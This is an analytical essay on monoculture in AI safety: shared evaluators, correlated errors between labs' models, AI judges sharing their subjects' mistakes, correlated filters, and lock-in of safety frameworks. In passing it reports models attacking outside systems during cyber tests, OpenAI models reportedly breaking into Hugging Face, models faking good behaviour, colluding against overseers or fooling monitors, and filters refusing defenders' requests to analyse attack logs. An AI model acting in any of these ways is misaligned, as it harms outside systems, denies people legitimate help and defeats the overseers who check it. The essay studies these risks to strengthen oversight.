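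Relying on the same safety tests could create false reassurance. After its incidents, Anthropic added a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise to its pre-release testing. If every lab adopted that exercise and trained its models to pass it, the models might learn to stop in that situation but still attack real systems in a slightly different one.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping some tests out of training. On one of these tests, it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. That is better evidence than improvement on the training exercises would be.

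Private tests are hard for outsiders to verify, which is one of Anterola and colleagues' complaints about the labs. An outside evaluator could keep a test secret from all the labs and still publish comparable results, but the labs would then depend heavily on that evaluator.

### The dispute over software monoculture

Computer security researchers have argued about this kind of dependence for more than twenty years. In 2003, Dan Geer and six colleagues, including Bruce Schneier, published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's software, so a single flaw could expose most of them to the same attack, and infected machines could quickly spread it to others. Geer and his colleagues wanted governments to encourage a mix of operating systems, particularly in critical industries.

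Marcus Ranum, another security expert, rejected their argument. When he and Schneier revisited the debate in 2010, Schneier still thought monoculture was dangerous but found three weaknesses in the 2003 analysis.

Schneier first objected that computers with the same operating system still differ in other ways, such as their firewalls, settings and updates. Even a very successful worm infected only a small fraction of the machines it could in theory have reached. He also thought the paper had underestimated the drawbacks of diversity, because experts who concentrate on one system can often make it safer than less expert staff can make two. Finally, two or three systems provide little diversity compared with a natural population, and an attacker who needs only one way into a network can pick the weakest system.

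A later accident gave both sides some support. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It disrupted airlines, hospitals and others at the same time, much as Geer and colleagues had feared, even though the product was meant to protect them. But the crash affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, and CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, although staff had to repair many machines by hand.

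Schneier's point about cost seems to apply well to AI evaluators, since few people can build these tests. His point about differences between computers is less reassuring here, because differences between users help only if some users are protected against the particular flaw. The four labs had different models and presumably different internal procedures, but none is known to have caught the open connection before July.

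His objection about the weakest system applies to only part of an evaluator's work. If several evaluators hold a dangerous model, the one with the worst security may let it out. But when they examine a model for hidden dangers, a weak evaluator doesn't cancel what a better one finds.

### One strong evaluator or several weaker ones

Suppose a lab can afford either one well-funded evaluator with an 80% chance of finding some danger in its model, or three weaker ones with a 40% chance each. If the weaker ones work independently, the chance that at least one finds the danger is

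1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

The two choices are then about equally good. But the weaker evaluators will probably miss many of the same dangers, just as separately written programs failed on the same inputs. If half of all dangers are too hard for any small evaluator, three together can find at most half. One strong evaluator is much better when the work needs expensive equipment, rare expertise or more time than a small team has.

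These figures assume that all three evaluators examine the same model. If three labs each hire a different small evaluator, a danger in any one model still has only a 40% chance of being found. This arrangement prevents one evaluator's mistake from affecting every lab, but to get a second opinion, a lab has to send the same model to more than one evaluator or let another lab test it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models.

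Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover problems. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR to review. This work made its staff look through records that their own search had missed.

It also matters who chooses the evaluators and who publishes their reports. If a lab can hire three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, the public learns of the danger only when all three find it. The chance that the public learns of it is then 0.4³, or 6.4%, compared with 78% if the lab must publish every report. Adding evaluators could therefore make the published results less reliable.

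Commercial pressure can have the same effect. Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that had Microsoft as a client, shortly after the 2003 paper appeared. An evaluator that depends on a few labs for its income has a similar reason to be careful about what it publishes. A single large evaluator might find it easier to resist one client, because a dissatisfied lab would have nowhere else to go. But if all its clients want the same thing, such as faster tests, it may be no more independent than a small one.

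Each extra evaluator adds to the risk that a test will be run unsafely. If a well-funded evaluator has a 2% chance each year of letting a model attack outside systems, and each of three weaker ones has a 5% chance, then using the three instead raises the yearly risk from 2% to about 14%. Their tests may well be worth it, but whoever decides to use them has to account for the added risk.

Labs could get some of both benefits by having several teams design their own tests and run them in the same well-protected environment. The teams might find different dangers, and the labs could spend more on securing and monitoring one place. But a mistake in that environment would affect every team, as Irregular's affected every lab, so people who didn't build it would need to check it often. The labs would also need a backup. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of trouble,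 and Irregular paused the affected tests. During such a pause, a lab with no other evaluator would have to delay its model or release it with less testing.

The companies involved have mostly responded by planning more shared practices. Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and OpenAI said it would bring together labs, evaluators and national institutes to work on the same subject. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside evaluators must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Accreditation could extend such requirements to every lab's evaluators. Common rules seem right for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown, because every evaluator needs them and one weak evaluator can harm outsiders. This reasoning doesn't apply to the tests themselves, because a second evaluator is most useful if it looks for something the first one didn't.

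## Whether different labs' models and safeguards fail together

Labs build their models separately, so one lab's model or safeguard might catch what another's misses, but only if they fail in different conditions. Separate teams of programmers often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, and researchers have begun to check whether AI models and their safeguards also fail together.

### The cheap alignment methods share their weaknesses

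Dung and Mai took seven alignment methods, which are meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and asked when each might fail. They considered six technical conditions:

- The model becomes extremely capable, or its abilities grow in a sudden jump.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Several AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
- Training on one narrow, harmful task makes the model behave badly in general, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
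- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises badly to new situations.

The seventh condition is that labs refuse to pay the method's "safety tax", meaning its extra cost or the performance it gives up.

| Method | How it works | Too costly? | Technical conditions in which it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | No | All except collusion |
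| AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers by a set of written rules | No | All six |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor's answers train a stronger model | No | All six |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Unclear | All except early deception |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust the model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | No | Early deception, bad generalisation |
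| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Yes | Possibly capability jumps and collusion |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | Yes | Bad generalisation |

(These entries follow Dung and Mai's summary table. Their text is a little harsher. It counts extreme capability as a problem for Scientist AI, and it warns of deception and collusion in iterated amplification.)

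Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training all need few extra resources because they fit the way labs already build models, by training on a huge amount of text and then adjusting the result. They also share five of the six technical weaknesses. According to this table, if a lab already uses human feedback, adding the other two would not protect it against any more of these weaknesses.

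Representation engineering would help more and needs few resources. It might still work in three of the five conditions where all three standard methods fail. Debate might cover a fourth, early deception, leaving only bad generalisation. But nobody has shown that debate works in training a leading model, so this combination is still a research proposal.

Dung and Mai expect private labs to avoid the most costly methods for fear of falling behind, and suggest that publicly funded projects might develop them instead. If they are right, labs' methods could fail together even if the labs don't copy one another or agree on anything, because each lab would choose what is affordable. Competition could then reduce the variety of safety work as well as the amount.

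The table contains theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory. It doesn't show how likely any of the conditions is, so five shared weaknesses could matter less than one unique to a single method. Two methods could also be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Researchers have to measure how often methods fail together, and so far they have mostly measured models answering questions.

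### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It used published results from two leaderboards. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

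When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

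Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, as one would expect. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. From the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the HELM results, one can estimate the agreement for two kinds of pair:

- Two models of average accuracy from the same company would choose the same wrong answer about 62% of the time.
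- Two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would do so about 74% of the time.

On the Hugging Face questions, by contrast, a shared developer or a shared architecture added more to the agreement than high accuracy did. Many of those models were open models that people can download and modify, so common ancestry may matter more among them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a different way. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure starts from the agreement one would expect by chance:

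κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they in fact agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. (The full version also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and takes account of how confident each model was.)

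Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike. This trend was stronger among models that had been trained further to follow instructions, and using an unusual architecture didn't seem to prevent it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested forecasts instead of exam questions. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events whose outcomes were already known. A model's error on each question was its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0.

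| Pair of models | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 |

The correlations hardly changed when Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. He compares these correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical between human forecasters, and concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

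That conclusion is too strong, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome and so can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two forecasters each picked random numbers between 15% and 85%, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, which is higher than for any pair in the study. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figures came from the same calculation on similar questions.

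Spiro shows that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and consulting all three wouldn't remove a bias they share. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to err on the same topics as the models, which might mean that the models learned their biases from human writing. This comparison covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence.

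### When one lab's model checks another's

Labs increasingly use AI models to grade other models' work, because the models produce too much for people to read. Even a checker from another lab will approve many of the errors it is supposed to catch if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades.

Suppose a model from lab A answers questions with four options, and a model from lab B checks each answer by working it out for itself. B is wrong 20% of the time. If B's errors are independent of A's, it will repeat A's mistake only when it is wrong too and happens to choose the same one of three wrong answers:

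0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 7%

Now suppose B is wrong on half of the questions A gets wrong, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as models did on HELM. B will then approve 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of A's mistakes, more than four times as many as before, even though B's overall accuracy hasn't changed.

Kim and colleagues used each model's answers to mark the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. A lab that uses last year's model to check this year's might therefore underrate the newer one, even if the two came from different companies.

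Goel and colleagues had nine models grade, without an answer key, the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions. One grader, a Qwen model, judged a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% correct to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

The correlation between a model's grade and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across all the judges. This is partly because better models both earned higher grades and resembled the judges more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore isn't enough to make the grading impartial.

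The same study gives a reason to want models that differ. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learned more from a weaker one when the two had initially made different mistakes, presumably because the weaker model had knowledge the stronger one lacked. This held across 12 pairs of small models and 15 tasks.

These results cover factual and reasoning questions, and the models tested are older than the ones labs now use. A judge that makes the same chemistry mistakes as another model might still detect the other model's lies. But deception could also be harder to detect than a wrong answer, because the model being checked may be trying to fool the judge. Anyone who uses one lab's model to monitor another's would need to measure how often it misses the behaviour it is meant to detect.

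### How much agreement is too much

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that nobody can say models agree too much without deciding how much they ought to agree. Garg and Raghavan had both worked on the research they criticise. Garg co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped prove a well-known theorem about the harms of shared algorithms.

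Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, and whether their result looks high or low depends on the baseline. Each company used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 companies, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. But if all 20 had judged perfectly, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and left out the other 75%.

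For exam questions, the earlier studies allowed for how accurate each model was but not for how hard each question was. Jo and colleagues added difficulty, using a method that psychologists developed for analysing human tests:

P(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. If this formula fully explains when each model is right, any two models' remaining errors are independent.

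When Jo and colleagues applied it to the HELM results, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The two filters in the earlier example show how this can happen. They failed together ten times as often as their overall failure rates would predict, and the entire excess arose because one kind of attack is hard for every filter.

Goel and colleagues considered this explanation and found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' analysis is more thorough because it estimates a separate difficulty for every answer option, which accounts for unusually tempting wrong answers.

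Their method can also hide real similarity. It learns which questions are hard from the models themselves, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will classify the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost independent, which is implausible for products of one company. The similarity became visible only as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's missed. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

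The evidence was clearer for the more varied Hugging Face models, which formed two groups that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that at least some of these models' similarity comes from shared origins, but they think the question is still open for HELM.

The objection weakens the claim that labs' models are alike because of how the labs train them, but it gives much less reason to think the danger is smaller. An attack that gets past every lab's filter does the same harm whether the filters share a flaw or the attack was hard to detect. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. If labs fail together because they use the same data or training methods, they could change some of them. If the problem is simply hard, adding another model of the same kind won't help much, and the labs need a different kind of check, such as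 a human expert or a limit on what the model can access.

### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Labs might accept some joint failures in return for a more accurate shared tool. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that this can be a mistake even if nothing unusual happens. In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same list of candidates, and each can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm.

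For a small example, suppose that one of three candidates is outstanding, and that hiring this person is worth 1 and hiring anyone else is worth 0. A company's own ranking puts the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and last 20% of the time. The shared algorithm does so 90% and 10% of the time. The companies choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Their average scores, with company A's first, are:

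| | B uses its own ranking | B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A uses its own ranking | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.44, 0.54 |
| A uses the algorithm | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.45 |

Companies A and B each score higher with the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both use it and score 0.45, although each would have scored 0.48 if both had used their own rankings. The algorithm puts the outstanding candidate last 10% of the time, and then both companies miss that person. With separate rankings, both miss the candidate only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

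Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two conditions, however accurate human evaluators are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both companies will adopt even though together they would do better if neither did. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second. Second, the company that chooses second must do better when the other has used a less accurate ranking.

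Despite the theorem, a shared algorithm can help if it is accurate enough. In the example, one that failed less than 4% of the time would be better for both companies than their own rankings. When sharing does harm, the losses can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples with three candidates, the companies lose about 4% of the value. In another with three companies and four candidates, each company's score falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under one standard model of how rankings go wrong, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in a related kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk".

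Unlike these companies, AI labs may benefit from separate tests only if they tell each other what they find. Suppose two labs are looking for the same hidden danger in their models. Each lab's own test misses it 20% of the time, independently of the other's, while a shared test misses it 10% of the time. If the labs share their findings, separate tests are better, because both miss the danger only 4% of the time. If they keep their findings secret, each lab has only its own result, so the shared test is better for both.

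Labs also have less reason than the companies to end up with the worse choice, because both labs can use a discovery, while only one company can hire a candidate. In the example, the best arrangement is for one lab to use the shared test and the other to keep its own, so that both miss the danger only 2% of the time. A lab that kept its own test would lose little if the other lab reported what it found, whereas a company that kept its own ranking would lose candidates to its rival.

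### When safeguards fail together

Most of the direct evidence is about models, and there is much less about the safeguards around them. One example involving safeguards is unlearning, a technique that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers proposed it as an addition to refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. But Goel and colleagues point out that later work found unlearning functions much like refusal training, so a lab that used both might count two layers of protection when it has something closer to one.

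Monitors may have a similar problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), the researchers gave several copies of a model the same questions and measured how often they were wrong together. They then estimated how many independent forecasters N copies are worth if their errors have a correlation of ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

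With a correlation of 0.70, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and adding more copies hardly helps.

Part of the cause was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer people or other models prefer. In one family of open models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. It also made the models more accurate, so a lab has good reason to use it. These figures compare copies of a single model, so they don't show that preference training makes different labs' models more alike. They suggest that a lab shouldn't rely on several copies of one well-trained model to check one another.

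Begin and colleagues found two partial remedies. Giving each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any clear loss of accuracy. Using models from different families reduced it to about 0.40, at which ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The experiments used small open models and one set of questions about common misconceptions, on which models may be unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

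Shared training data could make filters fail together too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why several models trained on the same data might all be wrong about something: chance in the training process, or data that contain no examples of it. Training another model on the same data can help with the first problem but not the second.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 known attacks is of a rare kind, and that a filter can recognise this kind only if its training data included at least one example. A random set of 1,000 attacks has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of including none. Five labs could get their data in three ways:

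| Training data | At least one filter misses the rare attack | All five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 attacks for every lab | 37% | 37% |
| A separate 1,000 attacks for each lab | 90% | 0.7% |
| All 5,000 attacks, pooled and shared | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Pooling is at least as good as the other arrangements in both columns. It makes the labs' data identical, but it also lets every lab learn from what any of them has seen. The danger is in sharing one small collection, as labs might if they all trained their filters on the same public dataset. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases the need for more data is unavoidable. In this example, each tenfold cut in the chance that everyone misses the attack takes about 2,300 more examples. Pooling wouldn't help with an attack that no lab had recorded.

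A filter can also fail by blocking someone it should have let through. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the people responding to the attack reportedly turned to an open Chinese model because American models refused to process the attack logs. Separately built filters could easily misclassify the defender as an attacker, because the logs contain the attacker's own commands. So the refusals don't necessarily mean that the American labs share a filter, and the logs may be another example of an input that is hard for everyone.

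Different filters can help defenders as well as the attackers in the earlier calculation, because anyone who can try all five labs needs only one filter to let a request through. If each filter wrongly refuses 20% of defensive requests, and the filters err independently, all five will refuse the same request about 0.03% of the time. If the labs shared one filter, they would all refuse the same 20% of requests.

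Labs could avoid some of this conflict by checking who is asking before deciding what to refuse. Anthropic's 2024 safeguards plan already allowed some flexibility for vetted partners. A company under attack would need approval in advance or within hours, and from more than one lab in case the first lab's model still refused.

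## How early choices become hard to reverse

Labs whose methods share a weakness could switch to different ones, but switching usually gets harder with time as staff learn the old methods, suppliers build tools for them, and regulators come to expect them. Economists call this path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones by making the alternatives harder to adopt. It can end in lock-in, where people keep using a practice even though they know of a better one or have good reason to think one exists.

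### Two kinds of adopter and two methods

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that lock-in can happen even if everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, two technologies compete and adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because experience leads to better versions.

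Suppose labs are choosing between two methods of safety testing. Each lab values the method it prefers at 10 points and the other at 8, and every earlier adoption of a method adds 1 point to its value. The labs happen to choose in this order:

| Lab | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B |
| 3 | A | 11 | 9 | A |
| 4 | A | 12 | 9 | A |
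| 5 | A | 13 | 9 | A |
| 6 | B | 12 | 11 | A |
| 7 | B | 13 | 11 | A |

Lab 6 prefers B but chooses A, because A is three adoptions ahead. Every later lab will also choose A, and each one widens the gap. Getting lab 6 to choose B would take an incentive of just over 1 point, but getting a twelfth lab with the same preference to do so would take just over 7. If labs 3, 4 and 5 had preferred B, the industry would have settled on B instead.

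With these numbers, one method gets three ahead after nine labs on average, and there is a 76% chance that this happens within the first dozen. But *Path Dependence*, Puffert's survey of the subject, gives a version in which each adoption adds only 0.1 points. One method must then lead by more than 20 adoptions to lock in, which is impossible with a dozen labs. So an industry this small can lock in only if each adoption matters a lot, or if others, such as auditors and lawmakers, adopt the method too.

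In this example, neither method is better for everyone. In a second version of the model, all adopters have the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 points at first and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone else, because B never gets the adoptions that would improve it. A hundred adopters get a total of 1,495 points from A, but would have gotten 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

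The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that someone would notice the opportunity. The owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. In this example, a sponsor could persuade the first 20 adopters to choose B with subsidies totaling about 63 points, after which B would attract adopters without help. The subsidies are much smaller than the gain of 390 points, but the amount needed grows if the sponsor waits.

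| Adoptions of A before the sponsor acts | Total payment needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63 points |
| 20 | 111 points |
| 80 | 334 points |

The sponsor would also have to know that B will improve faster than A. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, defended Arthur's model on the grounds that it describes cases where people can't foresee this. No one owns a method of safety testing, so a company that paid others to try one would have little chance of recovering its money. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) suggests that a central authority could pay for people to explore promising but less popular technologies.

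### The keyboard and the reactor

The most famous example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. By 1873, Christopher Sholes and his partners had developed a layout close to QWERTY while trying to stop their machine's metal arms from jamming. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) reports that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Inventors soon found ways to eliminate the jams, and some of their machines had a more sensible layout.

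According to David, QWERTY won because people developed touch typing for it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists couldn't easily learn a new layout, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak layout, its best-known rival. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critics' argument, describes the flaws in that evidence. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28% faster.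 But the Navy measured the two groups differently, which cut QWERTY's apparent gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, reportedly ran the experiment.

The critics were right about the Navy study, but as Puffert points out, they never answered David's argument about typing lessons. The studies the critics cite found that Dvorak's advantage was 2% to 6% at most, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates it at about 10%. So we may well use QWERTY because of its history, but retraining everyone would probably cost more than it gained. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY was a highly efficient solution to the problems of its time.

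Liebowitz and Margolis would call lock-in a market failure only if fixing it would be worth the cost. The same test is useful for AI safety practices. Critics of a practice need to show that switching to another would be worthwhile now, not just that the other would have been better if everyone had started with it.

Nuclear power is a more serious example. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this design came to dominate although engineers considered others better. The US Navy had adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. This gave light water a long head start when a civilian market emerged, and it was entrenched by the time competing designs were ready. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled reactors had once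 seemed likely to dominate.

The market and federal policy both shaped the industry. Federal policy directed the development of commercial nuclear technology and gave utilities incentives to invest in it, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). Cowan argued that other designs might have been better than light water if they had received as much development, but this is hard to test because they never did. Safety practices have the same problem. An approach that labs have spent years developing will probably outperform a new one in any fair test, even if the new one has more potential.

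### How the capability threshold spread

Safety frameworks built on capability thresholds also had a head start. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The European Union and California have since made published frameworks part of how the largest developers comply with the law.

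Each step probably made it more expensive for a lab to do something else.

| Step | What it added | What a lab with a different approach would face |
|---|---|---|
| First policies, 2023–24 | Staff expertise | Its staff would have to learn new skills |
| Testing software, 2023–24 | Tooling | It would have to adapt or rebuild its tests |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Public promises | It would have to explain why it had no thresholds |
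| Comparisons and grades, 2024–26 | Auditors and reviewers | They would mark its framework as incomplete |
| Laws, 2025–26 | Legal text | It would need a second document for regulators, or a change in the law |

Nobody has measured how hard these choices would be to reverse, and some may be easy. The testing software, for instance, could run many kinds of test unrelated to thresholds. The Seoul promise is more closely tied to them. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) quotes the companies' commitment to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be intolerable" and to assess whether a model has crossed them.

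METR's comparisons give some idea of how the approach spread. In August 2024, METR listed nine elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common. It then looked for them in frameworks from nine more companies, which made 81 possible matches. It had found 57 (70%) by the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and 62 (77%) by December 2025.

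These figures can't show whether the newer companies had good ideas of their own, because the list came from the first three companies. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, emphasize the risks of particular uses more than the other companies do. Some gaps in their frameworks may reflect this different view of the problem, but in METR's table they look like omissions.

#### Why organisations copy one another

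Arthur's adopters choose a technology because it has become more useful. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described other reasons why organisations become alike. Organisations may be forced to by more powerful ones, they may copy others because they don't know what works, or their staff may have had the same professional training.

All of these probably affected the labs. Governments asked for frameworks at Seoul, and some now require them. Labs had little evidence about which safety practices worked, so those that needed a framework quickly had good reason to borrow from the leaders. The specialists also form a small community. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework before grading it alongside other companies' frameworks.

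These reasons apply even if the framework doesn't work. A company that copies a well-known framework has something to show customers and regulators, whether or not its thresholds would prevent any harm. As more companies copy the framework, it looks more normal, which makes it more valuable to them but no more valuable to the public. The fact that twelve companies published similar documents is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are the right approach.

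### Standards for a young science

The danger of settling on a poor method is greatest when nobody can yet tell which methods are good. Paskov and colleagues give several reasons in their working paper to think AI evaluation was at that stage in 2024. Rewording a question could substantially change a model's score, and one test gave noisy results across ten runs even when the wording stayed the same. Meta had tested whether its Llama 3 model would refuse harmful requests, but the result was little guide to the danger in practice because anyone who downloaded the model could cheaply remove its safeguards.

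A detailed standard written then might have required every lab to keep using tests like these. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified the same year and used it in its safety testing, but by February 2026 an OpenAI audit had found that many of the test's problems were faulty. If a law had named that test, labs might still be reporting scores on it.

Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could backfire in two other ways. The extra work could keep new evaluators out of a field that has too few, and leave existing ones less time to experiment. Standards could also create a false sense of security, because it would be hard to tell whether they were working.

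However, they conclude that the European Union should set standards and keep changing them. They propose a taskforce of independent experts that would publish new versions of the standards regularly, perhaps every year. It would also identify areas where a standard wouldn't make anyone safer. They admit that the taskforce could become too slow, because it would need consensus and have to compete with the labs for staff.

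The main argument against waiting is that people form habits whether or not there is a standard, as they did with the QWERTY keyboard, which no committee chose. Railway history shows how expensive the results can be. Early builders chose the distance between the rails to suit local needs, and by the 1870s North America had six widely used gauges. The one that became standard there came from the coal tramways where the engineer George Stephenson had gained his early experience, and many engineers now consider it too narrow. But Puffert judges that having many gauges did much more harm than settling on a slightly worse one. North America fixed most of the problem quickly, but Spain still has its own gauge, which would cost an estimated $5 billion to convert.

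If AI labs wait for a better science of evaluation, each may build up years of results from its own tests, and those results would lose much of their value if the lab switched tests. Waiting also favours companies that are already dominant. Without an official standard, outsiders tend to judge newcomers by what the leaders do, as METR's list shows. But an early standard could favour the same companies if they write it.

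It seems safer to standardise how evaluators describe and run their tests than to standardise the tests themselves. Paskov and colleagues suggest, among other things, that evaluators should specify sample sizes, document their methods for drawing out a model's abilities, and use software that lets others run the same test. These rules would still be useful if the tests changed, and might make changing them easier, because a lab could run a new test on its existing software.

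Better software wouldn't remove every obstacle to switching. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but most people still typed on QWERTY because that was what they had learned.

### What Anthropic's rewrite shows about lock-in

Safety frameworks have not locked in completely. Anthropic, which published the first one, rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. Other labs have made large changes too. In early 2025, OpenAI's framework covered persuasion and let the company release only models with "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. The version it published that April dropped persuasion and allows the release of a "High" model with sufficient safeguards.

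The form of the frameworks has changed much less than their content. All three of the first labs still publish one, and each framework still has capability thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research. The new laws may partly explain this, since they make it harder for the largest developers to stop publishing a framework than to change what it promises. So the evidence fits a weaker kind of lock-in, in which labs can revise their frameworks but find it hard to abandon them.

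Anthropic's changes could be an improvement, because thresholds depend on tests that often give unclear results. Its Risk Reports can also cover dangers that have no threshold. If Anthropic's planned independent reviewers have enough access and can publish criticism, outsiders will learn more than they could from a statement about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

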